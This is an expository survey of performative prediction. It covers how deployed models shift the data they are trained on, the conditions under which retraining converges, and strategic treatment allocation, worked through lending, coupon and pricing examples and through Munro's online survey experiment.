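More data can't reduce the misspecification error M. The sampling error S shrinks roughly as 1/√n under regularity conditions, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

In the theory, each of the n records comes from its own randomly drawn θ. That is realistic if the learner can change the model between one person and the next, but a bank that has to publish one rule a month can try only one new θ a month. Having more applicants each month helps average out the noise in the records, but it doesn't provide data for values of θ between those the bank has tried.

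Lin and Zrnic simulated models with five and ten parameters. When the atlas was correct, the plug-in method quickly got close to the optimum, while performative gradient descent and derivative-free optimisation improved slowly. When they added a quadratic effect that the atlas left out, the plug-in method settled at a risk above the minimum. In the 2026 experiments in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, the plug-in method was also the fastest when the data shifted linearly, but it stalled on a problem where its linear Gaussian model was wrong. Lin and Zrnic suggest that a learner with little prior knowledge could use a neural network as the atlas, which would reduce misspecification but require more data.

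### Ruling out models without deploying them

Trying bad models on real applicants costs money. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measure the loss from such deployments as regret, which is the difference between the performative risk of the deployed model and that of the best model, summed over all deployments.

Their method relies on the fact that the bank knows its own loss function. After deploying θ, it can compute DPR(θ, θ′) for any other model θ′, because it can score θ′ on the records it has just collected. The only thing missing is how the records would differ under θ′. If D is ε-sensitive and the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the record, then

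|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ Lε‖θ − θ′‖.

Suppose the one-number bank has deployed θ = 4/3 and knows that ε is at most 0.25. On the records it has, a loan of 4 would have a loss of 2.67. The loss on a loan of 4 changes by 4 per unit of z, so the margin is 4 × 0.25 × (4 − 4/3), also 2.67. At best, then, a loan of 4 would break even, while the current loan makes a profit of 0.889, so the bank can rule out a loan of 4 without offering one. The same calculation for every other size leaves only loans between 0.89 and 2.67.

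The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues repeats this elimination with finer and finer grids of models. It needs a known bound on the sensitivity, but the performative risk need not be convex, and the loss can be arbitrarily irregular in θ. After T deployments, the excess risk of the final model is at most of order T^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring logarithms, where d is an effective dimension. In the worst case d is the number of parameters, and it is smaller when few models perform nearly as well as the best. For d = 10, halving this bound takes 4,096 times as many deployments. If the data shift linearly with θ, as in the push-forward example, a different version of the algorithm avoids this exponential dependence on dimension. Its total regret grows roughly as √T times a factor polynomial in the dimensions of θ and of the data.

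### What one deployment reveals

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses an option and sees only its reward. Chen and colleagues argue that methods based on D(θ) are short of data because each deployment "only gives a single feedback". This is true of derivative-free optimisation, which reduces thousands of records to their average loss, but not of the elimination method, in which a single deployment provides information about every model in the class. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider the extreme case where the data don't respond to the model at all. One large sample is then enough to find the best model, whereas a bandit learner would still have to try models one at a time. Kehrenberg and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey.

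Performative gradient descent uses every record to estimate the fixed-data term, but it reduces each deployment to an average to learn how the data shift. Each deployment therefore provides only one observation of the distribution map, even though the average is a vector.

The other half of the criticism is correct. T deployments give the bank data for only T values of θ, however many people respond. For any other θ, the bank has to rely on an assumption, such as a sensitivity bound, an atlas or a linear shift.

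For example, if the bank has deployed a model with 1,000 weights 50 times, it can compare the latest θ with at most 49 others. The least-squares step in performative gradient descent then has no information about at least 951 of the 1,000 directions and sets the slopes there to zero, as though the data did not respond. Izzo and colleagues avoid this by requiring at least as many past deployments as parameters. A strong enough assumption can reduce that number. If each feature responds linearly and only to its own weight, two deployments that differ in every weight are enough to measure all the slopes, apart from noise.

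### When the data also shift for other reasons

All of these methods assume that any difference in the data between two deployments is due to the model. Suppose the one-number bank raises its loan from 1 to 1.1 just as a recession lowers z by 0.05. The larger loan alone would have raised z from 1.25 to 1.275, but the bank observes 1.225. It estimates the slope as −0.25 when the true slope is 0.25, so the shift term has the wrong sign.

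The framework of *Partially Performative Prediction*, from June 2026, includes both kinds of change:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t.

P_t is a distribution that changes over time whatever the learner does, and α_t is its share of the data. The stable and optimal models can therefore change over time too, and the learner can at best track them.

The outside share can make retraining more reliable. If the bank's applicants respond so strongly that z rises by 1.5 for each unit of θ, retraining would diverge. But if half the records come from people who never react to the rule, z rises by only 0.75 per unit, and retraining converges as long as P_t stays the same. If P_t keeps changing, the regret relative to the moving stable model is bounded by a constant plus a multiple of the total distance that model moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works when outside conditions change slowly.

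The paper analyses methods that track the moving optimum by perturbing the deployed model. If the performative risk is convex at every step, their regret is at most of order d√T·(1 + the distance the optimum travels), where d is the number of parameters. This bound guarantees that the average regret goes to zero only if that distance grows more slowly than √T, so it does not cover an optimum that drifts at a steady rate.

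People can also take time to react, in which case the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one. Izzo and colleagues extended performative gradient descent to this case in December 2021.

### Where a map indexed by parameters works best

Pricing suits these methods well. A seller of five goods has five parameters, which are the prices customers see. Unlike with network weights, two different values of θ never give the same policy. The seller can also change prices often and has some idea of the form of the response, since demand usually falls as prices rise.

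The time each deployment takes matters as much as the number of parameters. With ten parameters, the 2026 method that perturbs each one needs 21 deployments per gradient step. An online shop that changes its prices daily could take a step every three weeks, but a college that admits students once a year would need 21 years. For a network with a million weights, each step would take 2,000,001 deployments.

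Testing a model on a small group first can reduce the resources needed for deployment, but the results may not hold for the full population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies cases such as a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The drivers in the test may react in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false. In the paper's analysis of German data on job seekers, the accuracy guarantee for the full population weakened as the predictions sent more people to job training.

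A learner with few parameters and frequent deployments can tolerate a wrong assumption about the form of the response, because it can keep testing that assumption. With few deployments, it depends much more on its assumptions. If a bank knows that applicants respond to a linear score by shifting their features in proportion to the weights, a plug-in fit needs little data and the parameters are a sensible input.

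## Retraining when the data depend on the function

A bank that is content with a stable model can retrain repeatedly instead of learning the distribution map, as long as people don't respond too strongly. We can measure the strength of their response by comparing the movement of the data with either the change in θ or the change in the function.

### The condition on parameters

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

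εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε is the sensitivity in θ. The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change per unit change in θ or in a record. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss across all directions of θ and all records.

If the deployed θ moves by one unit, the records move by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. In a loss with curvature γ, this change moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. So each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the one-number bank, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, which is why each round left a quarter of the remaining distance.

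If the loss has no curvature, retraining may never settle, even when people barely respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If θ starts slightly above zero, y is positive and retraining sets θ to −1. Now y is negative, and retraining sets θ to 1. The model alternates between the two ends forever, however small ε is.

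Neural networks fail the curvature condition. Suppose the best loan in the two-unit example is five times the applicant's savings. The original network and its swapped copy both lend 5x, so both have the lowest possible loss, but the network with parameters halfway between theirs lends 6x and has a higher loss. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss isn't convex in the parameters. It is still convex in the prediction f(x), because the squared error ½(f(x) − y)² is a quadratic in f(x) whatever network computes it.

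### The condition on predictions

Mofakhami and colleagues built their 2023 theorem on that observation. Let ‖f − f′‖² be the squared difference between two prediction functions, averaged over the original population. They make four assumptions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is never steeper than M.
- The data respond smoothly to the function: χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².
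- The average of (f − f′)² over the original population is at most C times its average over the population that any deployed function brings about.

The chi-squared divergence in the third assumption is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) = ∫ (p′(z) − p(z))²/p(z) dz,

where p and p′ are the densities of the records under f and f′. It is large when records that used to be rare become common. If the class of functions is convex, so that it contains every weighted average of its members, retraining converges to a unique stable function whenever

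√(Cε)·M/γ < 1.

The loss no longer has to be convex in θ. The square root appears because ε now multiplies a squared distance, so the value of ε isn't comparable with the 2020 value.

The proof compares two retrained functions, f₊ and f′₊, which the bank fits after deploying f and f′. Consider the slope of the expected loss at f′₊ in the direction of f₊. On the data from f′ it can't be negative, because f′₊ is already the best function there. On the data from f it must be −γ‖f₊ − f′₊‖² or lower, because f₊ is the best there and the loss is strongly convex. The change of data must account for the whole gap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can account for at most M·√χ²·‖f₊ − f′₊‖, and the third assumption replaces √χ² with √ε·‖f − f′‖. Dividing through gives

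‖f₊ − f′₊‖ ≤ (√ε·M/γ)·‖f − f′‖.

The distances between f₊ and f′₊ in this argument are averages over the data from f, while ‖f − f′‖ is an average over the original population. Expressing both as averages over the original population introduces the factor √C.

Networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, since the average of two six-unit networks may need twelve units. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, using squared error. It assumes that some network in the class comes within κ of the true average outcome and that the norm ratio is also bounded in the other direction. The rate doubles to 2√(Cε)·M/γ, and retraining is guaranteed only to end up within a distance proportional to κ of the stable function. Both results also assume that every round of training finds the best function in the class, which gradient descent on a network may not do.

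### Resample if rejected

The paper's worked example is a population in which rejected applicants try again. The model's output f(x), a scaled default risk, lies between 0 and 1 − δ, and the bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ. Another draw from the original population then replaces the rejected applicant, without a second check. If r(x) is the chance of rejection and r̄ its average, the new density is

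p_f(x) = p(x)·(1 − r(x) + r̄).

The bracket is never below δ, because r(x) is at most 1 and r̄ is at least δ. This makes C equal to 1/δ. The same bound in the denominator of the chi-squared divergence gives ε = 1/δ. With squared error and labels of 0 and 1 − δ, γ is 1 and M is 1 − δ, so the rate is

√(1/δ · 1/δ)·(1 − δ) = (1 − δ)/δ.

| δ, the lowest chance of rejection | Rate for a convex class | Rate for a network |
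|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 |

The theorem guarantees convergence for a convex class if δ is above 0.5, and for a network if δ is above about 0.67. A high δ helps convergence because it limits how much the model can affect who gets rejected. But at δ = 0.7, even the safest applicant has a 70% chance of rejection, so few lenders would meet the condition.

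Mofakhami and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a public credit dataset with 11 features, using a network with six hidden units. In their simulation, rejected applicants took new values for easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, from another record chosen at random, and kept their own values for features such as income. Retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem predicts, and also with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) at δ = 0.55, where convergence is not guaranteed for the network, and retraining still approached a stable point.

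Retraining should converge here for a simpler reason if each new draw brings its own outcome, so that the mix of applicants changes but the chance of default for people with features x stays the same. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that such a change has no effect on retraining under squared error, provided the class contains every function and no type of applicant disappears or newly appears. This is because the best prediction at x is the average outcome at x, however many applicants have those features. Retraining would then finish after one round for any δ, including 0.1. The rates in the table are worst cases, and they matter for models too simple to fit the average outcome everywhere.

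The credit experiment is harder than this because the relation between credit lines and default can change as well as the mix. That can happen when an applicant takes over someone else's credit lines but keeps their own default label.

### The price of chi-squared

The chi-squared divergence is infinite if the new policy produces records that were impossible under the old one. When applicants move from 60% to 60.1% cash to meet a higher threshold, the earth mover's distance between the old and new records is tiny, but the chi-squared divergence is infinite if nobody held 60.1% before. The same problem arises in the 2020 credit simulation, because applicants all shift their features by a fixed amount and generally land on values that no earlier record had.

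It would be convenient to keep the function distance and go back to the earth mover's distance for the data. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the theorem then fails. In their example the model is

f(x) = s·x/ε, with s = 2 + tanh(θ),

so s lies between 1 and 3. After deployment everyone has the same feature value, x = εs. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 15/4, so retraining picks a new factor s′ for which s′·s = 15/4. If s is 1.5, the next s is 2.5, and the one after that is 1.5 again. Retraining alternates between the two forever.

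The population moves by only ε each time, and ε can be as small as we like. With ε = 0.01, √C·ε·M/γ, which would have to be below 1, is about 0.09. But the predictions rise by s/ε for each unit of x, so a move of 0.01 changes them by s. The 2020 theorem excludes such cases by limiting how fast the gradient can change with the record, but the 2023 assumptions don't limit how steep the functions are.

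The bound M also restricts the choice of loss. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* argues that bounded gradients may not hold in complex applications. Squared error has a bounded gradient if predictions and outcomes stay within a fixed range. The slope of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, grows without bound as the predicted probability of the true class approaches zero. Rewriting cross-entropy in terms of log-odds bounds the slope, but then the loss flattens at the extremes and isn't strongly convex. Either way, the bank has to keep its predictions away from 0 and 1.

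### Where to measure the difference between functions

Averaging over the original population gives little weight to what a policy offers small groups, and none to what it offers groups that have no members yet. Suppose 1% of applicants hold all their savings in cash. A new policy raises their loans by one unit and changes nothing else, so ‖f − f′‖² is 0.01. If the larger loan leads another 20% of applicants to move all their savings into cash, the group grows from 1% to 21%, and the chi-squared divergence is about 0.2²/0.01, or 4. The sensitivity ε must then be at least 400, and the theorem would need M/γ to be below 0.05. Cases like this, in which a policy attracts people to something new, don't contradict the theorem, but it doesn't cover them because its assumptions fail.

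One could also measure the largest difference between the two policies at any x. In the example that distance is 1, and a sensitivity of about 4 is enough. This measure presumably fits applicants' behavior better, since they care about the best offer within reach and not about how many people currently qualify for it. But fitting a model to records controls its predictions only where there are records, so two retrained functions can agree closely on average and still differ a lot at a rare x. The proof needs a single distance that bounds both how much people's responses change and how much the retrained function changes, and neither distance bounds both well.

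Khorsandi and colleagues instead take the average over the population that the deployed function produces. This removes C from the condition, which becomes √ε·M/γ < 1, with ε defined by the new distance. In the convergence argument, they measure every distance on the population of the stable function, so they don't need to convert between distances. As people move, the average includes the places they have moved to, but it still ignores an attractive offer in a place that nobody has reached under the current policy. For resample-if-rejected, converting the old constants into the new one gives (1 − δ)/δ again.

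### Better rates and stronger feedback

Khorsandi and colleagues also proved that if the bank retrains only on its latest data, neither condition can be relaxed without further assumptions. The one-number bank shows this for the 2020 rate, because its distance to the stable point is multiplied by exactly εβ/γ each round.

A bank can do better by training on its old data as well as its latest. Suppose larger loans make applicants worse risks, so that z = 1 − 1.1θ. Retraining on only the latest data overshoots the stable point by more each time. If the bank trains on equal shares of its last two datasets, the overshoots partly cancel, and the distance to the stable point shrinks by about a quarter per round. In the credit test at δ = 0.55, using two datasets nearly halved the amount by which the applicants' response changed the model's loss. Longer histories reduced it further, but by a smaller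 amount each time.

Averaging datasets can't cancel the effect of the response if the response reinforces the model. With z = 1 + 1.1θ, the loans grow without limit whether the bank uses one dataset or two. Khorsandi and colleagues state that, when C is close to 1, using two datasets raises the limit on √ε·M/γ from 1 to about 1.155. The loan example suggests that this gain depends on the direction of the response. Khorsandi and colleagues also show that, in the 2020 setting, no weighting of past datasets can improve the worst-case rate by more than a factor of two.

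Hardt deals with reinforcement by penalising large predictions. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. The average watch time is s(x) + b·f(x), where s(x) reflects the quality of the video and b is the strength of the feedback. The platform minimises squared error plus λf(x)², so each round gives

f_{t+1}(x) = (s(x) + b·f_t(x))/(1 + λ).

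Unless it starts at the fixed point, retraining converges exactly when |b| < 1 + λ. This condition does not depend on s or on the smoothness of the functions. If b = 2 and there is no penalty, predictions grow without bound, and the only stable function is −s(x), which ranks the best videos last. If b = 2 and λ = 4 instead, predictions converge to s(x)/3, which ranks the videos correctly. That function is stable for the penalised loss but not for plain squared error. The exact threshold relies on the response being linear and the function class containing every function.

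*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* also uses a setting that the designer controls, the weight W. Training balances the size of θ against W times the prediction error. The paper defines sensitivity by how much the prediction error changes when the data shift, and proves that retraining converges if sensitivity times W is below 1. A small enough W therefore ensures convergence, but it also lets the model fit the data less closely.

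### Beyond the threshold

When εβ/γ is above 1, a stable point may still exist, but it can be hard to find by any algorithm, not just retraining. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is in general PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

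Their hard cases use the one-number bank's loss with a list of numbers in place of one:

½‖θ‖² − θᵀz, where z = g(θ).

Retraining replaces θ with g(θ), so a stable point is a fixed point of g. Take any smooth map T whose fixed points are hard to find and set g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ). Then g has the same fixed points as T, but for small λ it moves θ only slightly, which brings εβ/γ down to just above 1. Finding a stable point remains hard even if g is linear plus a constant and each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm that can only submit θ and receive g(θ) may need exponentially many rounds in the number of parameters.

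The change at 1 is abrupt, but an efficient algorithm still exists if εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a small enough amount relative to the required accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues warn against adding regularisation until the ratio falls below 1, since this can remove the stable points of interest. Writing D as a function of the policy wouldn't help either, because in these examples the parameters can serve directly as the predictions. The complexity of finding stable points in ordinary strategic classification, where the responses have more structure, is still open.

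Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the institution choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. They prove that the models produced by any no-regret algorithm form such a mixture. An algorithm is no-regret if the average difference in performance between its deployed models and the best single model on the same records goes to zero.

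No single model is stable for a population whose outcome is 1 when the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above. A mixture that predicts 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half has a squared error of 0.2601. The best fixed prediction for the resulting outcomes is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.01.

The result needs no sensitivity bound, and it covers jumps such as those that occur when schools give extra help to students below a cutoff. But the bank would have to accept that similar applicants may face different rules. The result also requires an algorithm with low regret. Gradient descent has low regret if the loss is convex in θ, so the result doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

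### Learning before deployment

All of these results assume that the bank can keep deploying models and collecting new data. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, ask what a learner can do with data from before any deployment. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Given enough data, a PAC learner must, with high probability, return a classifier whose performative risk is close to the lowest in its class.

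They assume that a person's outcome depends on the classifier only through its output for that person. If P(x) is the original chance of outcome 1, the chance after deployment is

a·P(x) + b,

where a and b take one pair of values for people whom the classifier labels 1 and another pair for everyone else. The expected error is then linear in P(x). The learner doesn't know P(x), but it can put each person's recorded outcome, 1 or 0, in its place and still get the right answer on average. It can therefore estimate the performative risk of every classifier without deploying any of them. Kirev and colleagues prove that any class learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under this kind of shift.

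A classifier can have low performative risk and still be undesirable. One of their examples is a diagnosis that affects the patient's health through stress. Suppose a disease would progress in 40% of patients of some type, and a pessimistic diagnosis raises this to 64%. An optimistic diagnosis is then wrong for 40% of them, and a pessimistic one for only 36%. The most accurate classifier therefore gives all of these patients the pessimistic diagnosis, which makes the disease progress in more of them.

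The learner also has to know a and b, at least approximately. Records from before deployment contain no information about how people respond to a classifier, and Kirev and colleagues prove that learning from those records alone is impossible if the shift can be arbitrary.

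## How the population's response changes the best policy

Retraining can settle on a policy that isn't the best one, so we can instead optimise the policy directly by asking how the performative value changes when people with features x get a slightly higher chance of treatment, π(x). If nobody responds to the policy, the value is the sum of f(x)π(x)τ(x) over all x, where f(x) is the share of people with features x. Each π(x) appears in only one term, so the best policy treats people wherever τ(x) is positive.

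*Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020; published in *Management Science* in 2025) studies this rule when people choose which features to show. In its model, a planner announces π, people pick their features x, and the planner treats each person with probability π(x). A person's own treatment effect doesn't depend on the features they pick. But the average effect among people who show x depends on who those people are, and the policy affects who shows x, so the average effect is written τ(x, π). This is why the average effect of lending to a cash holder fell when stock holders changed only the features they showed.

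### A coupon that attracts the wrong customers

Munro's main example is a shop that makes a $10 profit on a product, or $5 if the customer has a coupon. Half of its customers are always-buyers, who buy with or without a coupon. The other half are reluctant buyers, who never buy without a coupon and buy 75% of the time with one. A coupon therefore costs the shop $5 if it goes to an always-buyer and earns $3.75 on average if it goes to a reluctant buyer.

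The shop can't tell the two types apart. It sees only whether a customer leaves the product in the online cart for more than a few minutes (H) or buys it straight away (L). Reluctant buyers always leave it in the cart. Always-buyers buy straight away unless a coupon makes waiting worthwhile, and the cost of waiting is spread evenly among them from $0 to $10.

Suppose customers at L get no coupon and customers at H get one with probability d. An always-buyer who waits saves 5d on average, so those with a waiting cost below 5d will wait. That is a share d/2 of them. The profit per customer is then

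5 + 1.875d − 1.25d².

The 5 is what always-buyers bring in when there are no coupons. Reluctant buyers add ½ × 3.75 × d. The last term, ½ × d/2 × d × 5, is the loss on coupons that go to always-buyers.

| d | Always-buyers who wait | τ(H, π) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.75 | 5.000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.00 | 5.625 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 1.36 | 5.703 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.83 | 5.625 |

The cutoff rule, d = 1, gives a coupon to everyone in the group with a positive effect. It earns 5.625, the same as giving coupons to only half of that group. The best rule is d = 0.75, which earns 5.703. At d = 0.75, offering coupons at L would also discourage waiting, but it would lower the profit.

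Retraining would not find the best rule. Suppose the shop starts with no coupons, gives a few out at random and measures the effects. It finds 3.75 at H and −5 at L, and adopts the cutoff rule. Half of the always-buyers start waiting. When the shop measures again, by withholding coupons from a few customers at H, the effects are 0.83 and −5. The signs are the same, so the shop keeps the rule. The cutoff rule is performatively stable, but not optimal. If the shop started at d = 0.75, it would measure an effect of 1.36 at H, raise d to 1, and lose about 8 cents per customer.

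Customers have behaved like this in practice. Munro describes an Alibaba promotion, reported by Zhang and colleagues in 2018, for shoppers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours. Shoppers began leaving items in their carts that they might otherwise have bought immediately. Munro suggests that offering the promotion to 80% of these shoppers instead of all of them might have raised revenue, though nobody tested this.

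### The derivative with respect to the policy

When people respond, the derivative of the value with respect to π(x) is

f(x, π)τ(x, π) + s(x, π).

The first term is the gain from treating more of the people who currently show features x. The strategic term s is the effect of people changing their features because π(x) has changed. These terms correspond to the fixed-data and shift terms in the gradient for θ, but the derivative is with respect to the policy's output at x, so it contains no network weights.

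Munro (2022), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, an earlier version of the paper, splits the strategic term into two parts. In terms of treatment effects, it is

s(x, π) = Σ_z π(z)·[τ(z, π)·∂f(z, π)/∂π(x) + f(z, π)·∂τ(z, π)/∂π(x)].

The first part covers changes in who shows which features, and the second covers changes in what those features indicate. At the cutoff rule in the coupon example, raising d moves customers to H at a rate of 0.25 per unit of d. The average effect at H is 0.83, so the first part is 0.25 × 0.83, or about 0.21. But the customers who move are all always-buyers, who lower the average effect at H, so the second part is −1.46. The total is −1.25. Munro does the split with average profits instead of average effects, which gives −1.46 for the first part and 0.21 for the second, with the same total.

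We can get the total, s, more quickly. The newcomers arrive at a rate of 0.25, their chance of a coupon rises from 0 to d, and a coupon for one of them costs 5, so s = −0.25 × d × 5 = −1.25d. At d = 1, the first term of the derivative is 0.625 and s is −1.25, so the shop would gain by lowering d. At d = 0.75, the two terms cancel, at about 0.94 and −0.94.

The same derivative works when x is continuous. If the planner changes π by a small multiple of some function h, the value changes at the rate

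∫ h(x)·[f(x, π)τ(x, π) + s(x, π)] dx.

At the best policy, the bracket must be zero wherever π(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be negative where π(x) = 1 or positive where π(x) = 0. For a neural network, h is the change in π_θ(x) caused by a small change in a weight.

This derivative exists only if the population as a whole responds smoothly. Individuals can still switch abruptly, as the always-buyers do, as long as they don't all switch at the same point. Munro gives a counterexample in which people ignore their chance of treatment unless it exceeds 50%. If always-buyers behaved like that, the shop could set d = 0.5 and earn 5.94 without any of them waiting. Just above 0.5, many would start waiting at once and the profit would drop.

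Randomising also works only if people notice it. Munro considers people who respond as if anyone showing the favoured features were certain to be treated. In the coupon example, half of the always-buyers would then wait regardless of d, and profit would be 5 + 0.625d. The cutoff rule would be best again, because a lower d would withhold coupons from reluctant buyers without discouraging anyone from waiting.

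### When the cutoff rule is still best

In Munro's second example, a firm decides which customers should get an offer to upgrade. It earns $5 from any customer who doesn't get the offer. Half of the customers are basic users, who find the offer annoying and bring in only $1 if they get it. The other half are advanced users, who buy the upgrade and bring in $10. The firm sees only whether a customer has completed a certification course. Basic users never do. Half of the advanced users would take the course anyway, and this share rises to three quarters if everyone who completes it gets the offer. If the chance of an offer after the course is d, the profit is

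5 + 1.25d + 0.625d².

This keeps rising up to d = 1, where the firm earns 6.875. The people who change their behaviour are now those whom the firm wants to reach. As more advanced users take the course, not taking it becomes a clearer sign of a basic user, and the average effect among those who skip it falls from −1 to −2.2. (Munro's table gives −1.20 for the second figure, but the formula in the 2022 appendix gives −2.2.)

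Munro derives a condition that separates the two examples. If the average treatment effect is zero or positive among people who are just willing to switch features under the cutoff rule, no small change to the rule can improve it. Munro also assumes that the value is concave in π to conclude that the cutoff rule is the best of all policies. The value isn't concave in the upgrade example, but the cutoff rule is still the best policy there.

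A negative average effect among these people makes the cutoff rule fail only if the harm outweighs the gain from treating everyone else who shows the favoured features. In the example where the bank's stock holders only changed how they looked, if the number who move into cash is proportional to the chance of a loan d, the bank earns 50d − 12d². The bank loses money on every borrower who moved, but it still does best by lending to all cash holders.

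These calculations include only the value to the planner. In Munro's coupon model, the rule that is best for the shop leaves customers worse off on average than the cutoff rule does.

### Randomising or raising the bar

The coupon example has only two signals, so the shop can't require stronger evidence than a product left in the cart. Munro also simulates a version with a continuous measure of behaviour, where the chance of a coupon follows a logistic curve. The best curve for customers who don't respond is nearly a step and earns $5.72 per customer. When always-buyers respond, the same curve earns $5.49. The best curve for that population rises more gradually and earns $5.55, which recovers about a quarter of the loss.

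With a continuous measure, the planner could also keep a sharp threshold and make it stricter. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies this option. Suppose a person's original score equals their treatment effect, being treated is worth 1 to them, and raising the score by m costs m². Everyone is then willing to raise their score by up to 1. If the threshold is 0, people with effects as low as −1 get treated. If the threshold is 1, only people whose original score was 0 or higher will reach it, and these are the people the planner wants to treat. The policy is still a cutoff rule in Munro's sense, and the planner doesn't need to randomise.

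This works perfectly only if everyone finds it equally hard to raise their score. If the cost for some people is 4m² instead, they can raise their score by only 0.5, and a threshold of 1 excludes those with effects between 0 and 0.5. Bong simulated three groups with different costs. Welfare was 0.163 with an uncorrected threshold, 0.285 with the best common threshold, and 0.297, almost the maximum, with a separate threshold for each group. But separate thresholds may be illegal. Bong's measure of welfare also leaves out the cost of raising scores. In the example with a threshold of 1, that cost is almost as large as the treatment's value for someone with an effect just above zero. Bong considers only rules without randomisation, so the results don't show whether randomising would beat the best common threshold when costs differ.

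### Learning the best policy by experiment

An ordinary A/B test gives the treatment to a random half of people, whatever their features. In such a test nobody has a reason to leave a product in the cart, so the shop measures effects of 3.75 at H and −5 at L and learns nothing about how many always-buyers would wait. Populations with very different responses give the same test results:

| Highest waiting cost | Profit from the cutoff rule | Best d | Profit from the best rule |
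|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 4.375 | 0.375 | 5.352 |
| $10 | 5.625 | 0.75 | 5.703 |
| $20 | 6.250 | 1 | 6.250 |

If the highest cost is $5, following the A/B test is worse than offering no coupons. No cutoff rule is stable in that case. When everyone at H gets a coupon, all the always-buyers wait and the average effect at H becomes negative, so the shop stops offering coupons. The always-buyers then stop waiting, the effect returns to 3.75, and the shop starts offering coupons again.

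To find the best d, the shop has to try different policies and see how people respond to each. Munro proposes using Bayesian optimisation for this. In each period the planner deploys one policy and records the average outcome. The planner then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, to the results so far, which gives an estimate of every policy's value and the uncertainty of each estimate. The next policy deployed is the one whose estimated value plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest. Early on, this rule favours policies unlike any the planner has tried, and later it concentrates on those that have done well.

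The method doesn't require a model of why people respond or a concave value, and it still works if people change their outcomes along with their features. Munro applies the same policy to everyone within a period so that people have time to find out about it and adjust. Because the planner never compares two policies at the same time, the method is vulnerable to seasonal changes. Munro suggests that separate groups could face different policies if people learn about the rules only from others in their own group.

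The regret from the search depends on how many probabilities the planner has to set. If x can take k values, a policy consists of k probabilities, and the regret after T periods is at most of order √(T·(log T)^(k+1)) if the value function is as smooth as the method assumes. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per period falls below 1 after about 93 periods when k = 2, and after about 5 × 10¹⁷ periods when k = 10. If x consists of ten yes-or-no features, k is 1,024, because each combination of features has its own probability.

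Chen and colleagues credit Munro with treating the policy function as the intervention, but say that the optimisation can't scale beyond a one-dimensional feature. This is slightly too strong, because a planner can restrict the search to policies with few parameters, such as the logistic curve, which has two for a single feature. With 100 features, though, the curve has 101 parameters, and each deployment still provides only one average outcome to guide the search.

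### An online experiment

Munro used a survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to test whether people respond to such a rule. The survey asked people how much they liked maths, from 1 to 5, and invited them to give a solution to 2x² − 5x = 3. In the first wave, everyone received $0.10 for completing the survey, and solving the equation earned nothing extra. In the second wave, a correct answer earned a $1 bonus. Munro analysed the first 316 respondents in each wave.

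| | No bonus | $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Like maths (4 or 5 out of 5) | 43% | 49% |
| Correct answer, all | 41% | 60% |
| Correct answer, like maths | 56% | 72% |
| Correct answer, others | 29% | 48% |

The overall increase of 19 percentage points is large compared with the standard errors of 2.7 points in each wave. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond to the bonus, although different people took part in each wave and Munro did not assign them to waves at random. It provides much less evidence about who responds. Correct answers rose by 16 points among people who like maths and by 19 among the others, and this 3-point difference is well within sampling error.

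The experiment had no real treatment effects, so Munro assumed that the planner gains 5 from each bonus that goes to someone who likes maths and loses 6 from each one that goes to someone else. In the 2022 version, Munro calculates that the average effect among people with correct answers falls from 0.57 in the first wave to 0.50 in the second. Munro then fitted a model of people's costs to the survey. In that model, the best policy is to pay the bonus for 66% of correct answers and never for wrong ones. The 66% figure is uncertain because it depends on how costly people find the equation. For people who like maths, the upper end of the range of costs is estimated from the survey at $3.30, with a standard error of $2.30.

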